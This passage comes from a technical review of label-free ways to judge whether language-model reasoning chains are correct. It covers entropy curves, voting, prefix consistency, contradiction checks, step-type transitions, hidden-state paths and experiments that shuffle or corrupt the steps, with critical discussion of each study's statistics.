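Cochran replicated Zhao's central result. Accepted chains were more accurate for every model on both benchmarks, and the confidence interval for the accuracy gap excluded zero in seven of the eight model-benchmark combinations. On Qwen2.5, the model Zhao used, the gaps of 9.6 and 27.5 points were close to Zhao's full-benchmark gaps of 11.5 and 33.3. The number of rises predicted correctness in all eight combinations. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 88.8% with no rises to 47.1% with three or more. Cochran also confirmed that the number of rises matters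 much more than their size.

Cochran had set a correlation between −0.10 and 0.10 as the criterion for "no relation", and the total drop's correlation with correctness met it in only two of the eight combinations. In the other six, a larger drop went with right answers, sometimes strongly. This is compatible with Zhao's measurement, which covered only Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, where Cochran also found almost no correlation. However, it contradicts the general lesson a reader might take from Zhao's paper, that the size of the drop never matters.

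The final entropy, computed from the last set of five answers alone, ranked chains better than the pass/fail flag in all eight combinations. Part of that advantage comes from the flag having only two values, but final entropy also beat the number of rises, which takes many values, in seven of the eight. On the measure in Zhao's paper, which averages the error rate over different levels of coverage, final entropy beat the flag in six or seven combinations, depending on a detail of the calculation that the paper doesn't specify. If this holds up, most of the sampling along the chain is unnecessary, because five continuations near the end are more informative than a pass/fail check of the whole curve.

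Stopping early loses much of the signal. Zhao had reported that the first two changes in entropy recovered 76% of the accuracy gap with 60% of the compute, but Cochran recovered 50% of the gap on GSM8K and 22% on MATH-500 using Qwen2.5.

Combining signals worked better than using the flag alone, but it required labelled chains. Cochran trained a simple statistical model on the number of rises and the final level of agreement, using 60% of the labelled chains. On the rest of Qwen2.5's chains, at the same coverage as the flag, the statistical model reduced the error rate among accepted chains by 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K and 15.5 on MATH-500.

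The flag was nearly useless on the distilled model, where it accepted 17 of 1,319 chains on GSM8K and 3 of 500 on MATH-500. The 48.9-point gap in the table is therefore based on those 17 chains, and the interval for the 10-point gap runs from −26 to 78. Final entropy did better on this model than on any other, with an AUROC of about 80%, though Cochran's scoring of correctness probably inflates that figure.

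### Effects of step cutting, token limits and scoring

Each additional cut adds another point at which the entropy can rise. If each change independently had a 10% chance of being a rise, the filter would accept 81% of chains with two changes, 43% with eight and 8% with 24. A different rule for cutting the same text can therefore turn an accepted chain into a rejected one.

Cochran's rule suited some models better than others. The prompt asked for each step on its own line, but the program split chains only at blank lines. Mistral often followed the instruction literally, so the program treated a whole solution as one step. Cochran excluded 14.0% of Mistral's GSM8K chains for having fewer than two usable steps. The rest had a median of three measurements, which left two chances for a rise and helps explain why the filter accepted 69.3% of them. Qwen2.5's chains had a median of 7 steps when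 split at blank lines and 25 when split at every line break.

The program also counted at most eight steps, merging everything later into the eighth. About half of Qwen2.5's MATH-500 chains reached this limit. Cochran had planned to compare several cutting rules but did not do so.

A token limit can cut a chain off mid-solution, and the chain's entropies do not show when this has happened. Cochran allowed 600 tokens, and 36.0% of Qwen2.5's MATH-500 chains needed more. In Cochran's set-up, 45.0% needed more than Zhao's limit of 512 tokens, but Zhao does not report a figure. Unfinished chains might have explained why the total drop in entropy predicted correctness, since they would end with high entropy and tend to be wrong. Cochran therefore repeated the run with a limit of 1,280 tokens, which left only 3.2% of chains unfinished. The correlation rose, and the accuracy gap barely changed, at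 25.4 points.

The token limits affected the distilled model more. Even with 4,096 tokens, 11 of its chains for 50 MATH-500 problems did not finish. It scored 34.0% on GSM8K, far below its usual level, which Cochran attributes to the 600-token limit. The limit can't fully explain the low score, because fewer than one in five of the model's GSM8K chains reached it in an earlier sample.

The scoring may have contributed. When a chain already contains its answer, the model often adds nothing, so Cochran's program uses the continuations from one step earlier. In a closer check of 100 of Qwen2.5's MATH-500 chains, this happened with 65 of the 67 finished chains and none of the 33 unfinished ones. If a long chain's later steps have been merged into one, the previous step may be far from the end, and a continuation of 150 tokens may not reach it. On GSM8K the program would then take whatever number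 came last as the answer.

Cochran did not score the answer in the chain itself. A chain counted as right if the most common answer among the last five continuations was right, and the final entropy comes from those same five answers. When they scatter, the most common one is less likely to be right, which gives final entropy an advantage that has little to do with the chain. On the 100 chains, Cochran scored the chain's own answer instead. The AUROC of final entropy fell from 77.2% to 69.8%, while that of the number of rises stayed at 66.0%. Final entropy was still ahead, but by 4 points rather than 11. (Zhao does not say which answer the original study scored.)

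The filter's verdicts also vary from run to run. It gave the same verdict on 83.3% of the problems in Cochran's two runs of Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, which had limits of 600 and 1,280 tokens. It accepted about one chain in seven in each run, so unrelated verdicts at those rates would agree on about 75% of the problems. Some variation is legitimate because the model wrote a new chain each time, but an acceptance is weak evidence that the model can solve the problem reliably.

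### Voting among complete chains

Self-consistency, the usual label-free alternative, dates from 2022. It judges an answer by its share of the vote among several chains, without using the steps. In Zhao's pilot, accuracy was 63.0% for a single chain, 66.0% for a vote among three, and 65.3% for a vote among five.

The gains can be larger on harder problems. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) tested voting on five open-weight reasoning models of 9 to 120 billion parameters. The largest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, solved 33.8% of the science problems in FrontierScience-Olympiad with one chain and 50.0% with enough votes. On AIME 2025, which has 30 competition mathematics problems, its score rose from 78.9% to 90.0%.

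The score then stopped improving at 90.0%, even with more votes drawn from the pool of 128 chains. On 30 problems, that means a wrong answer won the vote on three. Voting picks the model's most common answer, so if most chains misread the parentheses in the running example, adding more chains only makes 105 more likely to win.

### Restarting a chain partway

Iwase and colleagues propose a way to weight votes unequally. They cut each chain after 75% of its tokens, have the model rewrite the rest, and check whether it reaches the same answer. They call this signal prefix consistency. It doesn't require the model's token probabilities.

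Right answers came back more often than wrong ones for all five models on all four benchmarks, three of which were mathematics contests. With GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, for example, right answers came back 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3%. As a signal of correctness, this had an AUROC between 54% and 80%, usually around 70%. It beat every competing signal, including the model's token probabilities and its own rating of its answer, in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

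These AUROC figures are not comparable with Cochran's. Iwase and colleagues compared right and wrong chains for the same problem and then averaged over problems. Cochran compared chains across problems, so a score could get a high AUROC there just by separating easy problems from hard ones. The within-problem comparison is stricter, but it leaves out every problem on which the chains were all right or all wrong.

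The weighted vote counts both the original and the rewritten answer. In the version that worked best on the hardest problems, an answer that appears both times gets eight times the weight of one that appears once. Across the 20 combinations, this method nearly matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. It did not reduce token use with Nvidia's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model on AIME 2025, where a single chain was already right 90.2% of the time.

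A theorem shows when the weighted vote can find a right answer that only a minority of chains reach. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, and right answers come back with probability r and wrong ones with probability w. With enough chains, ordinary voting finds the right answer only if more than half the chains reach it, while the weighted vote finds it if the share that reach it exceeds w/(r + w). With the FrontierScience-Olympiad figures for GPT-OSS-120B, that threshold is 22.3/(66.0 + 22.3), or about 25%. Those figures are averages, and the threshold is higher for a problem whose wrong answer is unusually stable.

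The 105 chain shows how a wrong answer can be stable. Cutting it three-quarters of the way through keeps both 5 + 9 = 14 and 7 × 14 = 98. The model only has to add 7, so it will reach 105 again almost every time, and that answer will get full weight. Restarting a chain tests only the steps after the cut and keeps any earlier mistakes. On AIME 2025, GPT-OSS-120B's wrong answers came back 61.7% of the time, the highest rate in the study. Iwase and colleagues did not establish why, but they suggest that mathematical errors may often be internally consistent miscalculations.

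### Comparing the reasoning behind the answers

Chains may reach the same answer through conflicting reasoning. Xu, Diao and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, treat such conflicts as a sign that the answer may be wrong. In one of their examples, GPT-4 was asked for the nationality of the actor who plays a Russian hostage taker in the film *Hostage for a Day*. Four of its five chains answered American, and one gave the correct answer, Canadian. A majority vote would have accepted the wrong answer, but the method flagged it because the chains contained conflicting information about the actor.

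The method compares every pair of chains with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another. For each sentence in one chain, it finds the sentence in the other chain that supports it best, and subtracts the probability of contradiction from the probability of support. The sentence with the lowest result sets the score for the pair. As Xu and colleagues describe it in the published version, the average over all pairs, s, lies between −1 and 1. If v of the five chains gave the winning answer, the final score is

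½ × [2(v − 2.5)/5 + s].

For questions with open-ended answers, the method flags the winning answer as wrong if this score is below zero. With four votes out of five, the first term in the brackets is 0.6, so the chains must contradict each other strongly enough to bring s below −0.6. With five votes the first term is 1, and since s is always greater than −1, the score cannot fall below zero. The method can therefore never flag a unanimous answer to an open-ended question, however badly the chains conflict. (For yes/no and multiple-choice questions the threshold is 0.4, which makes it possible.)

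Xu and colleagues tested the method on their benchmark R2PE, which has about 38,000 sets of five chains from models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Mixtral. The questions cover mathematics, physics, common sense and general knowledge. They measured performance by F1 score, which balances the share of flagged answers that are wrong against the share of wrong answers that are flagged. Compared with counting votes, the method raised F1 by 5.1 points on average. The gain was 4.2 points on GSM8K and 9.8 on 2WikiMultihop, whose questions require combining several facts.

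The gain comes with many false alarms. Of the answers GPT-4 gave to HotpotQA, another set of multi-fact questions, that vote counting had accepted, the method rejected 68 wrong ones and 53 right ones. Xu and colleagues read through the 53 right answers and found that the sentence-comparing model had made a mistake in 18. In 14, some chains included extra but correct information, and in 7, the chains took different routes to the same answer. In the remaining 14, the chains did conflict, even though their shared answer was right.

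### Confidence in the answer after each step

When a question has fixed options, researchers can measure a model's confidence without sampling. *Chain-of-Probe* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) adds the words "So, the answer is (" before the first sentence of a chain and after each sentence, and records the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D. A chain's score is the average probability of its final answer over all these points, plus the average change in that probability per step. The score favours chains in which the model's confidence in the final answer is high throughout or rises.

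Seven open-weight models, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, generated five chains per question on multiple-choice benchmarks. Choosing the highest-scoring chain outperformed a majority vote by 0.7 points on average. Because that difference is small, the score's main advantage over voting is that it also selects a particular chain.

Many of the confidence curves were flat. On about half of the questions in MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, Llama 2 70B preferred the same option from before the first sentence to the end. It was right on 86% of those and on 39% of the rest. Wang and colleagues conclude that models tend to settle early on easy questions, so steady confidence may reflect the question more than the reasoning. A steady preference can also be wrong, as it was on 14% of such questions for the 70-billion-parameter model and 41% for the 7-billion-parameter version.

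Most of these methods would be hard to try on the strongest current models. Zhao's measure and prefix consistency both need the full chain and a way to make the model continue from a chosen point, but many closed frontier models hide their reasoning or show only a summary, as Iwase and colleagues note. Comparing the text of several chains needs less access, and Xu and colleagues included the closed models GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, but both date from 2023. None of these experiments covers a frontier model from late 2026. Such models make fewer mistakes on problems like these, but it is unclear whether their remaining mistakes are any less confident. Chen found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all missed the same 17 problems, which is a reason to doubt that they are.

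### Right answers from wrong chains

Nearly all of these results are based on the final answer alone, so a chain that reaches the right answer by luck counts as a success, and a filter that rejects it is marked wrong. This probably affected the 14 HotpotQA cases in which chains with the same right answer contradicted each other. Two contradictory statements can't both be true, so at least one chain in each case likely contained an error, and the scoring counted the method's detection of it as a false alarm.

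Wang and colleagues also checked the reasoning, and found errors in about 20% of the chains with correct answers. Of the chains that Cochran's filter accepted for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, 88.8% had the right answer. If the same error rate applied to them, about 71% of the accepted chains would have both the right answer and sound reasoning. The true rate could be higher or lower, since the models and questions were different.

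Wang and colleagues also trained a decision tree to recognise faulty chains from the pattern of the model's confidence, which often dropped at a wrong step, but not when the model was confident in its error. Having the model try again whenever the tree flagged a chain raised accuracy by 13% on average, where accuracy required both correct reasoning and a correct answer.

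## Studies of step sequence and graph shape

Feng and colleagues measured how uncertain DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 8B were as they worked through competition mathematics problems. They cut chains off at several points, told the model to conclude, and sampled eight answers at each cut. Entropy fell along the chain in much the same way for both models and was low at the end whether or not the answer was right, so it was little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. They therefore left entropy out of their main analysis and looked at the shape of the chain, particularly how much of it the model had abandoned.

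### Counting abandoned steps

Feng and colleagues gave each chain to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked for its reasoning graph in Graphviz, a text format for drawing graphs. When the chain gives up on an approach, the next attempt branches off from the point where the abandoned one started. Claude colours successful steps blue and failed attempts pink. The failed-step fraction is then

FSF = failed nodes / all nodes.

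Suppose a model working on 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) first multiplies 7 by 14, skipping the outer parentheses, then goes back to correct this and reaches 147. If the graph has 16 nodes and five belong to the abandoned attempt, the score is 5/16, or 0.31. The 105 chain abandons none of its three steps, so it scores 0. Lower scores are meant to be better, so the measure ranks the wrong chain above the right one.

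Feng and colleagues acknowledge this case in their footnote. "Failed" means only that the model abandoned a branch, whether or not its steps were correct. A mistake that the model corrects therefore raises the fraction, while an undetected mistake leaves it unchanged. Someone without an answer key mostly needs help with the undetected mistakes.

The measure carries information on average. Feng and colleagues tested ten reasoning models, from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter distilled model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on 300 problems from HARP, a collection of US competition mathematics, and the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. They generated 16 chains per question and scored only the final answers. Like Iwase and colleagues, they compared only chains for the same question, so differences in difficulty could not create a correlation.

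Among chains for the same question, those with a lower failed-step fraction were more often right, and the correlation was statistically significant for all ten models on both sets. Shorter chains and chains with less review of earlier steps also tended to be right more often, but less consistently. For Claude 3.7 on mathematics, chains with more review were more often right. How early the first failed step came made little or no difference.

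### Reranking and editing

In a test with 64 chains per problem, choosing the chain with the lowest failed-step fraction raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by roughly 5–13% over a random choice. It also raised accuracy for every model on GPQA Diamond. The procedure needs no answer labels, because it involves no fitting and Claude draws the graphs without seeing the correct answers. Feng and colleagues also point out that Claude 3.7 was the weakest of the tested models at mathematics, so its graphs are unlikely to reflect a better solution of its own.

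They compared this choice with choosing at random, by length or by amount of reviewing, but not with a majority vote. A vote needs only the 64 chains, whereas the failed-step fraction also requires a graph of each one. In the study by Iwase and colleagues, voting raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on the same 30 AIME problems by 11 points, so it is unclear whether the graphs would add anything beyond voting.

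Simple structural scores can also fail badly on a new set of problems. When Feng and colleagues repeated the test on HARP, accuracy fell to zero if they chose either Qwen's shortest chain or the one with the least reviewing. They suspect that Qwen had seen many of these problems in training.

Choosing chains by any score that correlates with correctness would raise accuracy, so the reranking result doesn't by itself show causation, though Feng and colleagues describe it as causal evidence. Their editing test comes closer to showing a cause. They took 80 wrong HARP chains from DeepSeek R1 and 160 from GPT-OSS-120B and cut each one off at the end of a failed branch. The model then continued each chain eight times with the branch intact, eight times with it removed, and eight times with a short summary in its place. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer.

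| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the branch helped in all four cases, and Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed attempt keeps influencing the model after it has backtracked. This seems plausible, but all the chains had ended in a wrong answer, and removing a branch lets the model restart from an earlier point, which may explain some of the gain. The experiment had no control that removed an equally long successful stretch, so it can't separate the benefit of restarting earlier from the harm done by the failed branch. The method also applies only to chains with a visible failed branch,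 which the 105 chain lacks.

### Transitions between kinds of step

A model can also go astray without abandoning anything, for example by checking the same result repeatedly. Statistics over step types can detect this. Li and colleagues took seven of their eight types from Alan Schoenfeld, who studied recordings of students thinking aloud as they solved mathematics problems. These are reading, analysing, planning, implementing (mostly calculating), exploring, verifying and monitoring. Li and colleagues added answering. GPT-5 and human annotators chose the same type for 86% of 7,067 sentences.

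The statistic comes from counting how often each type follows each other type. A chain tagged plan, implement, verify, implement, answer has four transitions, each occurring once. With eight types, the counts fill an 8 × 8 matrix. The 105 and 147 chains have the same sequence of types, so they also have the same matrix.

Li and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate the probability that an answer is right. The features were the 64 transition counts, the share of tokens in each type, and some measures of length. Fitting the weights requires answer labels, so they used 500 labelled chains from five open reasoning models on Omni-MATH problems.

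The weight largest in magnitude was −0.54, for the share of the chain spent exploring. With the other features held fixed, an increase of one standard deviation in this share multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(−0.54), or about 0.58. Moving from exploring to monitoring (+0.41) or analysing (+0.31) was associated with right answers, while moving straight to verifying (−0.45) or answering (−0.41) was associated with wrong ones. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that successful chains include a review of progress after exploring, whereas unsuccessful ones continue without it or end too soon.

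These weights were fitted to 500 chains and are weak evidence of how well the classifier would rank new ones. The regression also doesn't control for which problem each chain is solving, so some of the weight on exploring may reflect that models explore more when a problem is hard. This could explain an apparent conflict with Feng and colleagues. In the regression, a larger share of verifying went with right answers, but when Feng and colleagues compared chains for the same question, more reviewing went with wrong answers for most models.

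A threshold on such a statistic would also need to be reset for each kind of problem. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3-32B used 10.5% of its tokens for verifying on Omni-MATH problems and 55.9% on much easier ones from GSM8K. Two models without a reasoning mode switched on did no exploring on GSM8K, so the feature with the largest weight would have been zero for all their chains.

*PRISM* (Chang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) uses only four step types (setup, computation, verification and final answer) and converts the counts of transitions between them into probabilities. If 70 of 100 computation steps are followed by another computation step, 20 by a verification step and 10 by a final answer, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A table of these probabilities defines a Markov chain, a model in which the next step's type depends only on the current type or the last few. Building the table requires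 no answer labels, because a language model tags the steps and the rest is counting. Labels are needed only to find out which transitions are typical of right answers.

Chang and colleagues compared how often one type of step led to another in right and wrong chains, using four open reasoning models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, science and general problems. In wrong chains, computation led to verification 4.1 percentage points more often than in right ones, and verification led back to computation 5.9 points less often. They describe the wrong chains as stuck in unproductive checking. But the figures pool all models and benchmarks, so weaker models and harder benchmarks contribute more of the wrong chains, which may explain part of the differences.

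A gap of this size, even if real, is weak evidence of whether a single chain is right. Suppose verification leads back to computation 35% of the time in right chains and 29% of the time in wrong ones, and each chain has 20 verification steps. Right chains return to computation 7 times on average and wrong ones 5.8 times, but in both groups the count varies by about 2 from chain to chain. If the steps are independent, ranking chains by the number of returns has an AUROC of about 66%.

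Wrong chains also differ from right ones in opposite directions depending on their length. Chang and colleagues divided the failures into long ones, with at least 100 steps, and short ones. Long failures typically proposed an answer 28% of the way through and returned to the answer stage repeatedly. Short failures typically proposed one 58% of the way through and stopped soon afterwards. Compared with right chains, long failures went from computation to an answer 1.4 points less often, and short failures 3.7 points more often. A filter that rejects chains for making this move too often would catch some short failures but favour long ones.

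Prompt wording can change these probabilities more than correctness does. When Chang and colleagues added "Be concise." to the prompt for one model, Bespoke-Stratos-7B, on GPQA Diamond, the probability of going from computation to verification rose from 20.5% to 28.4%. That increase is almost twice the gap between right and wrong chains and is in the direction associated with wrong chains, yet accuracy rose slightly, from 35.9% to 38.9%. A filter calibrated on the original prompt would have rated the model's chains as more likely to be wrong, even though accuracy had not fallen.

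### Progress and hesitation in hidden states

In *Beyond Scalars*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for similar patterns without tagging the text. At every token, a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that it uses to predict the next token. The successive states form a path. Jiang and colleagues measure the path's displacement, which is the distance between its two ends divided by the number of tokens, and its curvature, which is how sharply it bends on average. They treat high displacement as progress and high curvature as hesitation.

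The method relies on labels more than the others do. It uses chains labelled right or wrong to find eight directions in which the movements of the two groups differ most, and measures the path only along those. It then fits a bell-shaped distribution to the displacement and curvature of each group, and assigns a new chain to the group whose distribution fits it better. Performance levelled off at around 400 labelled chains. Classifying a new chain requires no label, but it does require access to the model's hidden states, which rules out closed models.

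Across four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and six benchmarks, the AUROC ranged from 62% to 87%. Jiang and colleagues report that a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the right chains also accepted between 42.5% and 82.8% of the wrong ones. On GSM8K with DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, it accepted 65% of the wrong chains, even though the AUROC was 81%.

Most of this signal may come from where the path ends. For the same model, a simple classifier that uses only the final hidden state had an AUROC less than one point lower on GSM8K and MATH, but seven points lower on GPQA. Similarly, Cochran found that the final entropy value was usually more informative than the shape of the entropy curve.

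Jiang and colleagues also sorted the states along the path into reflection, exploration and certainty. Exploration led to certainty about 16% of the time in correct chains and under 5% in wrong ones. It fell back to reflection 25% of the time in correct chains and 37% in wrong ones. These results resemble PRISM's, and a confidently wrong chain would probably show no hesitation here either.

### Matching the order of a reference solution

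A program can compare the order of a chain's steps with the order in a worked solution, but this requires far more than an answer key. Barrios and Jin (2026) built the CRYSTAL benchmark for this comparison in *Beyond Final Answers*. It has 6,372 questions about images, with an average of 11.6 reference steps per question. Four open models wrote candidate steps after seeing the question, the image and the correct answer. A program merged similar steps, then a fifth model and a human annotator checked the result.

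To score a chain, a program pairs its steps with reference steps of similar meaning and finds the longest increasing subsequence, the largest set of matched steps that are already in the right relative order. The score is the size of this set divided by the number of matched steps. If five matched steps come in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, the largest set has three steps, for example 1, 3, 5, so the score is 3/5. A chain with only two matched steps, in the right order, scores 2/2, or 1.

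Short chains have a large advantage under this rule because, as Barrios and Jin say, two or three matched steps are trivially ordered. Among 20 models, MiniCPM-v2.6 (8 billion parameters) had the highest order score, 0.854, but averaged only 1.3 steps per question and answered 26% of the questions correctly. InternVL3.5-1B came second at 0.807, with 2.5 steps per question and 30% correct. GPT-5-mini wrote 7.6 steps per question and scored 0.560, but answered 56% correctly. When Barrios and Jin trained InternVL3.5-4B to write fuller chains, its accuracy rose from 37.6% to 45.8% while its order score fell from 0.775 to 0.562.

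These scores are also hard to interpret because the score expected by chance falls as more steps are matched. One matched step always scores 1, while two steps in random order average 0.75 and seven average 0.50. GPT-5-mini matched about seven steps per question, so its score of 0.560 is only slightly better than chance, although this comparison is rough because the number of matches varies between questions.

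It would be surprising if GPT-5-mini wrote its steps in nearly random order, and loose matching may partly explain why it appears to. A human annotator judged 100 pairs of steps and disagreed with the program on 16, each time because the program had matched steps with different meanings. A false match puts a step in a more or less arbitrary position. The reference may also be only one of several valid solutions, as Barrios and Jin acknowledge.

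The recommended combined score multiplies a measure of how well the matched steps cover the reference by (0.7 + 0.3 × the order score). This removes the advantage of very short chains, but the combined score still isn't a guide to correctness. Gemma3-4B scored 0.547 and GPT-5 scored 0.539, though Gemma answered 29% of the questions correctly and GPT-5 answered 58%.

### Keeping what several chains share

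Other chains for the same question can replace a reference solution. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* after finding that the correct answer helps little in locating faulty steps. They asked four models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to find the faulty steps in written solutions, with and without the answer. The answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons.

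The CRAFT method samples five chains and filters them in two stages. The first stage finds terms that recur across the chains and measures how much each step's vocabulary overlaps with them. It deletes steps whose overlap is more than one standard deviation below the average. If the overlaps followed a bell curve, that would remove about 16% of the steps.

In the second stage, a language model turns each remaining chain into a graph and gives every link a confidence score. A link's weight is 0.7 times that score plus 0.3 times the overlap in wording between the two steps. The program adds up a link's weights over all the chains that contain it, divides by five, and deletes the link if the result is below 0.3. It also deletes any step left without links. Finally, the model writes a new chain that follows the merged graph. The new chains averaged 7 to 8 steps, compared with 13 to 40 in the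 originals.

Suppose every link has a weight of 0.9 in each chain where it occurs. Averaged over five chains, a link that occurs in one gets 0.9/5 = 0.18 and is removed, while a link that occurs in two gets 0.36 and is kept. The filter always removes a link found in only one of the five chains, because no weight can exceed 1 and the average is therefore at most 0.2. If four chains go from 5 + 9 = 14 to 7 × 14 = 98 and the fifth goes to 14 + 7 = 21, the filter keeps the wrong step, with a weight of 0.72, and removes the right one. Ling and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that consensus can amplify an error when many chains share it. Sampling more chains would not save the right step if it still occurred in only a fifth of them, because its link would still average 0.18.

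For mathematics, the method also removes calculations that are provably incorrect. This kind of check can catch 14 + 7 = 23 no matter how many chains contain it, but not 7 × 14 = 98, because that equation is true.

Ling and colleagues tested CRAFT with GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on two sets of logic problems and two sets of competition mathematics problems, and scored the final answers. CRAFT had the highest accuracy of 13 methods in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. On OlympiadBench, for example, GPT-5.4-nano got 63.2% of the problems right with CRAFT, 57.6% with a majority vote and 44.1% with a single ordinary chain.

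Consensus seems to account for only a small part of this gain. Ling and colleagues also ran the method on a single chain, which left no other chains to compare it with. On OlympiadBench, Gemini then got 73.8% right, compared with 75.6% for five chains in the same set of runs and 61.6% for an ordinary chain. Across all eight combinations, using five chains instead of one added 2.4 points on average. Most of the gain probably comes from having the model rewrite its solution step by step from a graph. An extra pass specific to the type of problem, which they used on one of the logic sets and for Gemini on mathematics, may also contribute.

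The evidence that the new chains contain better reasoning is weaker. In Ling and colleagues' comparison, the new chains did better than ordinary ones on automatic scores for grammar, fluency, similarity to the problem statement, and absence of contradictions with it. None of these scores measures whether a step follows from the steps before it.

A separate test suggests that language models can draw such graphs reliably when the reasoning is sound. Ling and colleagues wrote 500 known proofs as numbered steps and had three versions of GPT-5.4 recover the links between them. The three did about equally well, and on most proofs they recovered every link. All the proofs were valid, so the test doesn't show what the models draw when a step doesn't follow, which is the case a filter is meant to catch.

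### When several orders are valid

CRAFT writes its new chain by putting the steps of the merged graph in a topological order, in which every step comes after the steps it uses. Most graphs have more than one such order. For example, a solution that totals a shopping bill might have four steps that each compute the cost of one item and a fifth that adds the costs. The first four steps can come in any order, so there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 valid orders.

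A score that compares a chain with one reference order varies widely across these 24 solutions. If the reference lists the items as 1, 2, 3, 4 and the total as 5, the order 4, 3, 2, 1, 5 scores only 2/5. The average over all 24 valid orders is 0.68. The order 5, 1, 2, 3, 4, which states the total before any of the costs, scores 4/5, higher than 14 of the 24 valid orders and equal to nine others.

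A graph can represent all 24 solutions at once, because it records only which steps support which. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, define the support of a step as a smallest set of earlier steps that, together with the problem, is enough to derive it. They use the model's probabilities to measure how strongly it relies on earlier steps when it writes each new one. They call a chain unfaithful to the extent that the model relies on steps outside the support, and inefficient to the extent that the reliance goes into steps that never lead to the answer.

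Unlike the failed-step fraction, these measures don't depend on explicit statements in the chain that a branch is being abandoned. On mathematics problems and questions that require combining several facts, unfaithfulness was consistently associated with greater uncertainty about the answer. Neither measure was strongly or consistently related to whether the answer was right.

The running example suggests one reason. Every step of the 105 chain has its support and leads to the answer, so the chain has no inefficiency. If the model relied only on those supports when it wrote the chain, the chain has no unfaithfulness either.

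## Experiments that reorder or corrupt the steps

Correct and incorrect chains that differ in step order usually also differ in content, length and difficulty, and a correlation can't show which difference matters. Experiments can separate the effect of order from that of content by shuffling the steps without rewording them, or by changing the numbers and keeping the steps in order.

### Invalid examples in the prompt

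An early experiment of this kind altered the worked solutions that chain-of-thought prompting puts before a new problem. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, rewrote eight such solutions so that the reasoning was invalid. They gave them to text-davinci-002, a 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model, ahead of 800 GSM8K problems. (This Wang is not the one behind *Chain-of-Probe*.)

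In one of the eight, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution is 32 + 42 = 74, then 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid solution subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. The invalid solution still refers to the right people and chocolates, each step builds on the previous one, and the final answer is correct.

Two other versions kept the valid solution's form. One shuffled its numbers and phrases, so a total could appear before the amounts that make it up. The other replaced the chocolates with an unrelated story about someone's hair and used different numbers.

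| Worked solutions in the prompt | Right answers on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None, only final answers | 15.4% |
| Valid | 48.5% |
| Invalid, but relevant and in order | 39.5% |
| Out of order | 23.1% |
| Irrelevant | 11.0% |

Valid solutions added 33.1 points and invalid ones added 24.1, so the invalid ones gave 73% of the benefit. Wang and colleagues' figure of 80–90% is higher because it compares total scores, which include problems the model could solve without the solutions.

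The last two rows are harder to interpret. Shuffling numbers and phrases separately also made the statements false (in one version Leah's sister starts with 35 chocolates), so the 23.1% doesn't measure the effect of order alone. The irrelevant solutions also end in the wrong answer to the problem above them.

Although the reasoning in the examples was invalid, the model's own chain was almost always valid when it reached a right answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned to reason in pretraining, and that the examples mainly showed it what form its output should take. Flan-PaLM, a Google model trained on chains for problems like these, barely needed the examples even to learn the form. It got 63.8% right with valid examples and between 63.9% and 65.8% with each of seven altered sets.

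### Training on altered chains

Bad reasoning might do more harm in training data than in a prompt, because training changes a model more. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long chains from another open model, QwQ-32B-Preview, all of which had reached the right answer. They then repeated the training with altered chains. (This Li is not the one who tagged sentences with Schoenfeld's step types.) The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, scored by final answer.

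| Training chains | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.2% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Chains with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits randomised | 62.0% |
| Every digit randomised | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

(The paper gives 56.7% for the untrained model, but the four benchmark scores it lists average 54.2%. By the paper's figure, training on shuffled chains did slight harm. By the corrected one, it helped by about two points.)

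Small differences in the table mean little. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. Li and colleagues also removed words such as "wait" and "but" from the chains. Average accuracy was 62.3% with a fifth of these words removed, 65.9% with half removed and 63.0% with all removed. The lack of a consistent trend suggests that much of this variation is noise. The ten-point gap between correct and shuffled chains is much harder to dismiss as noise.

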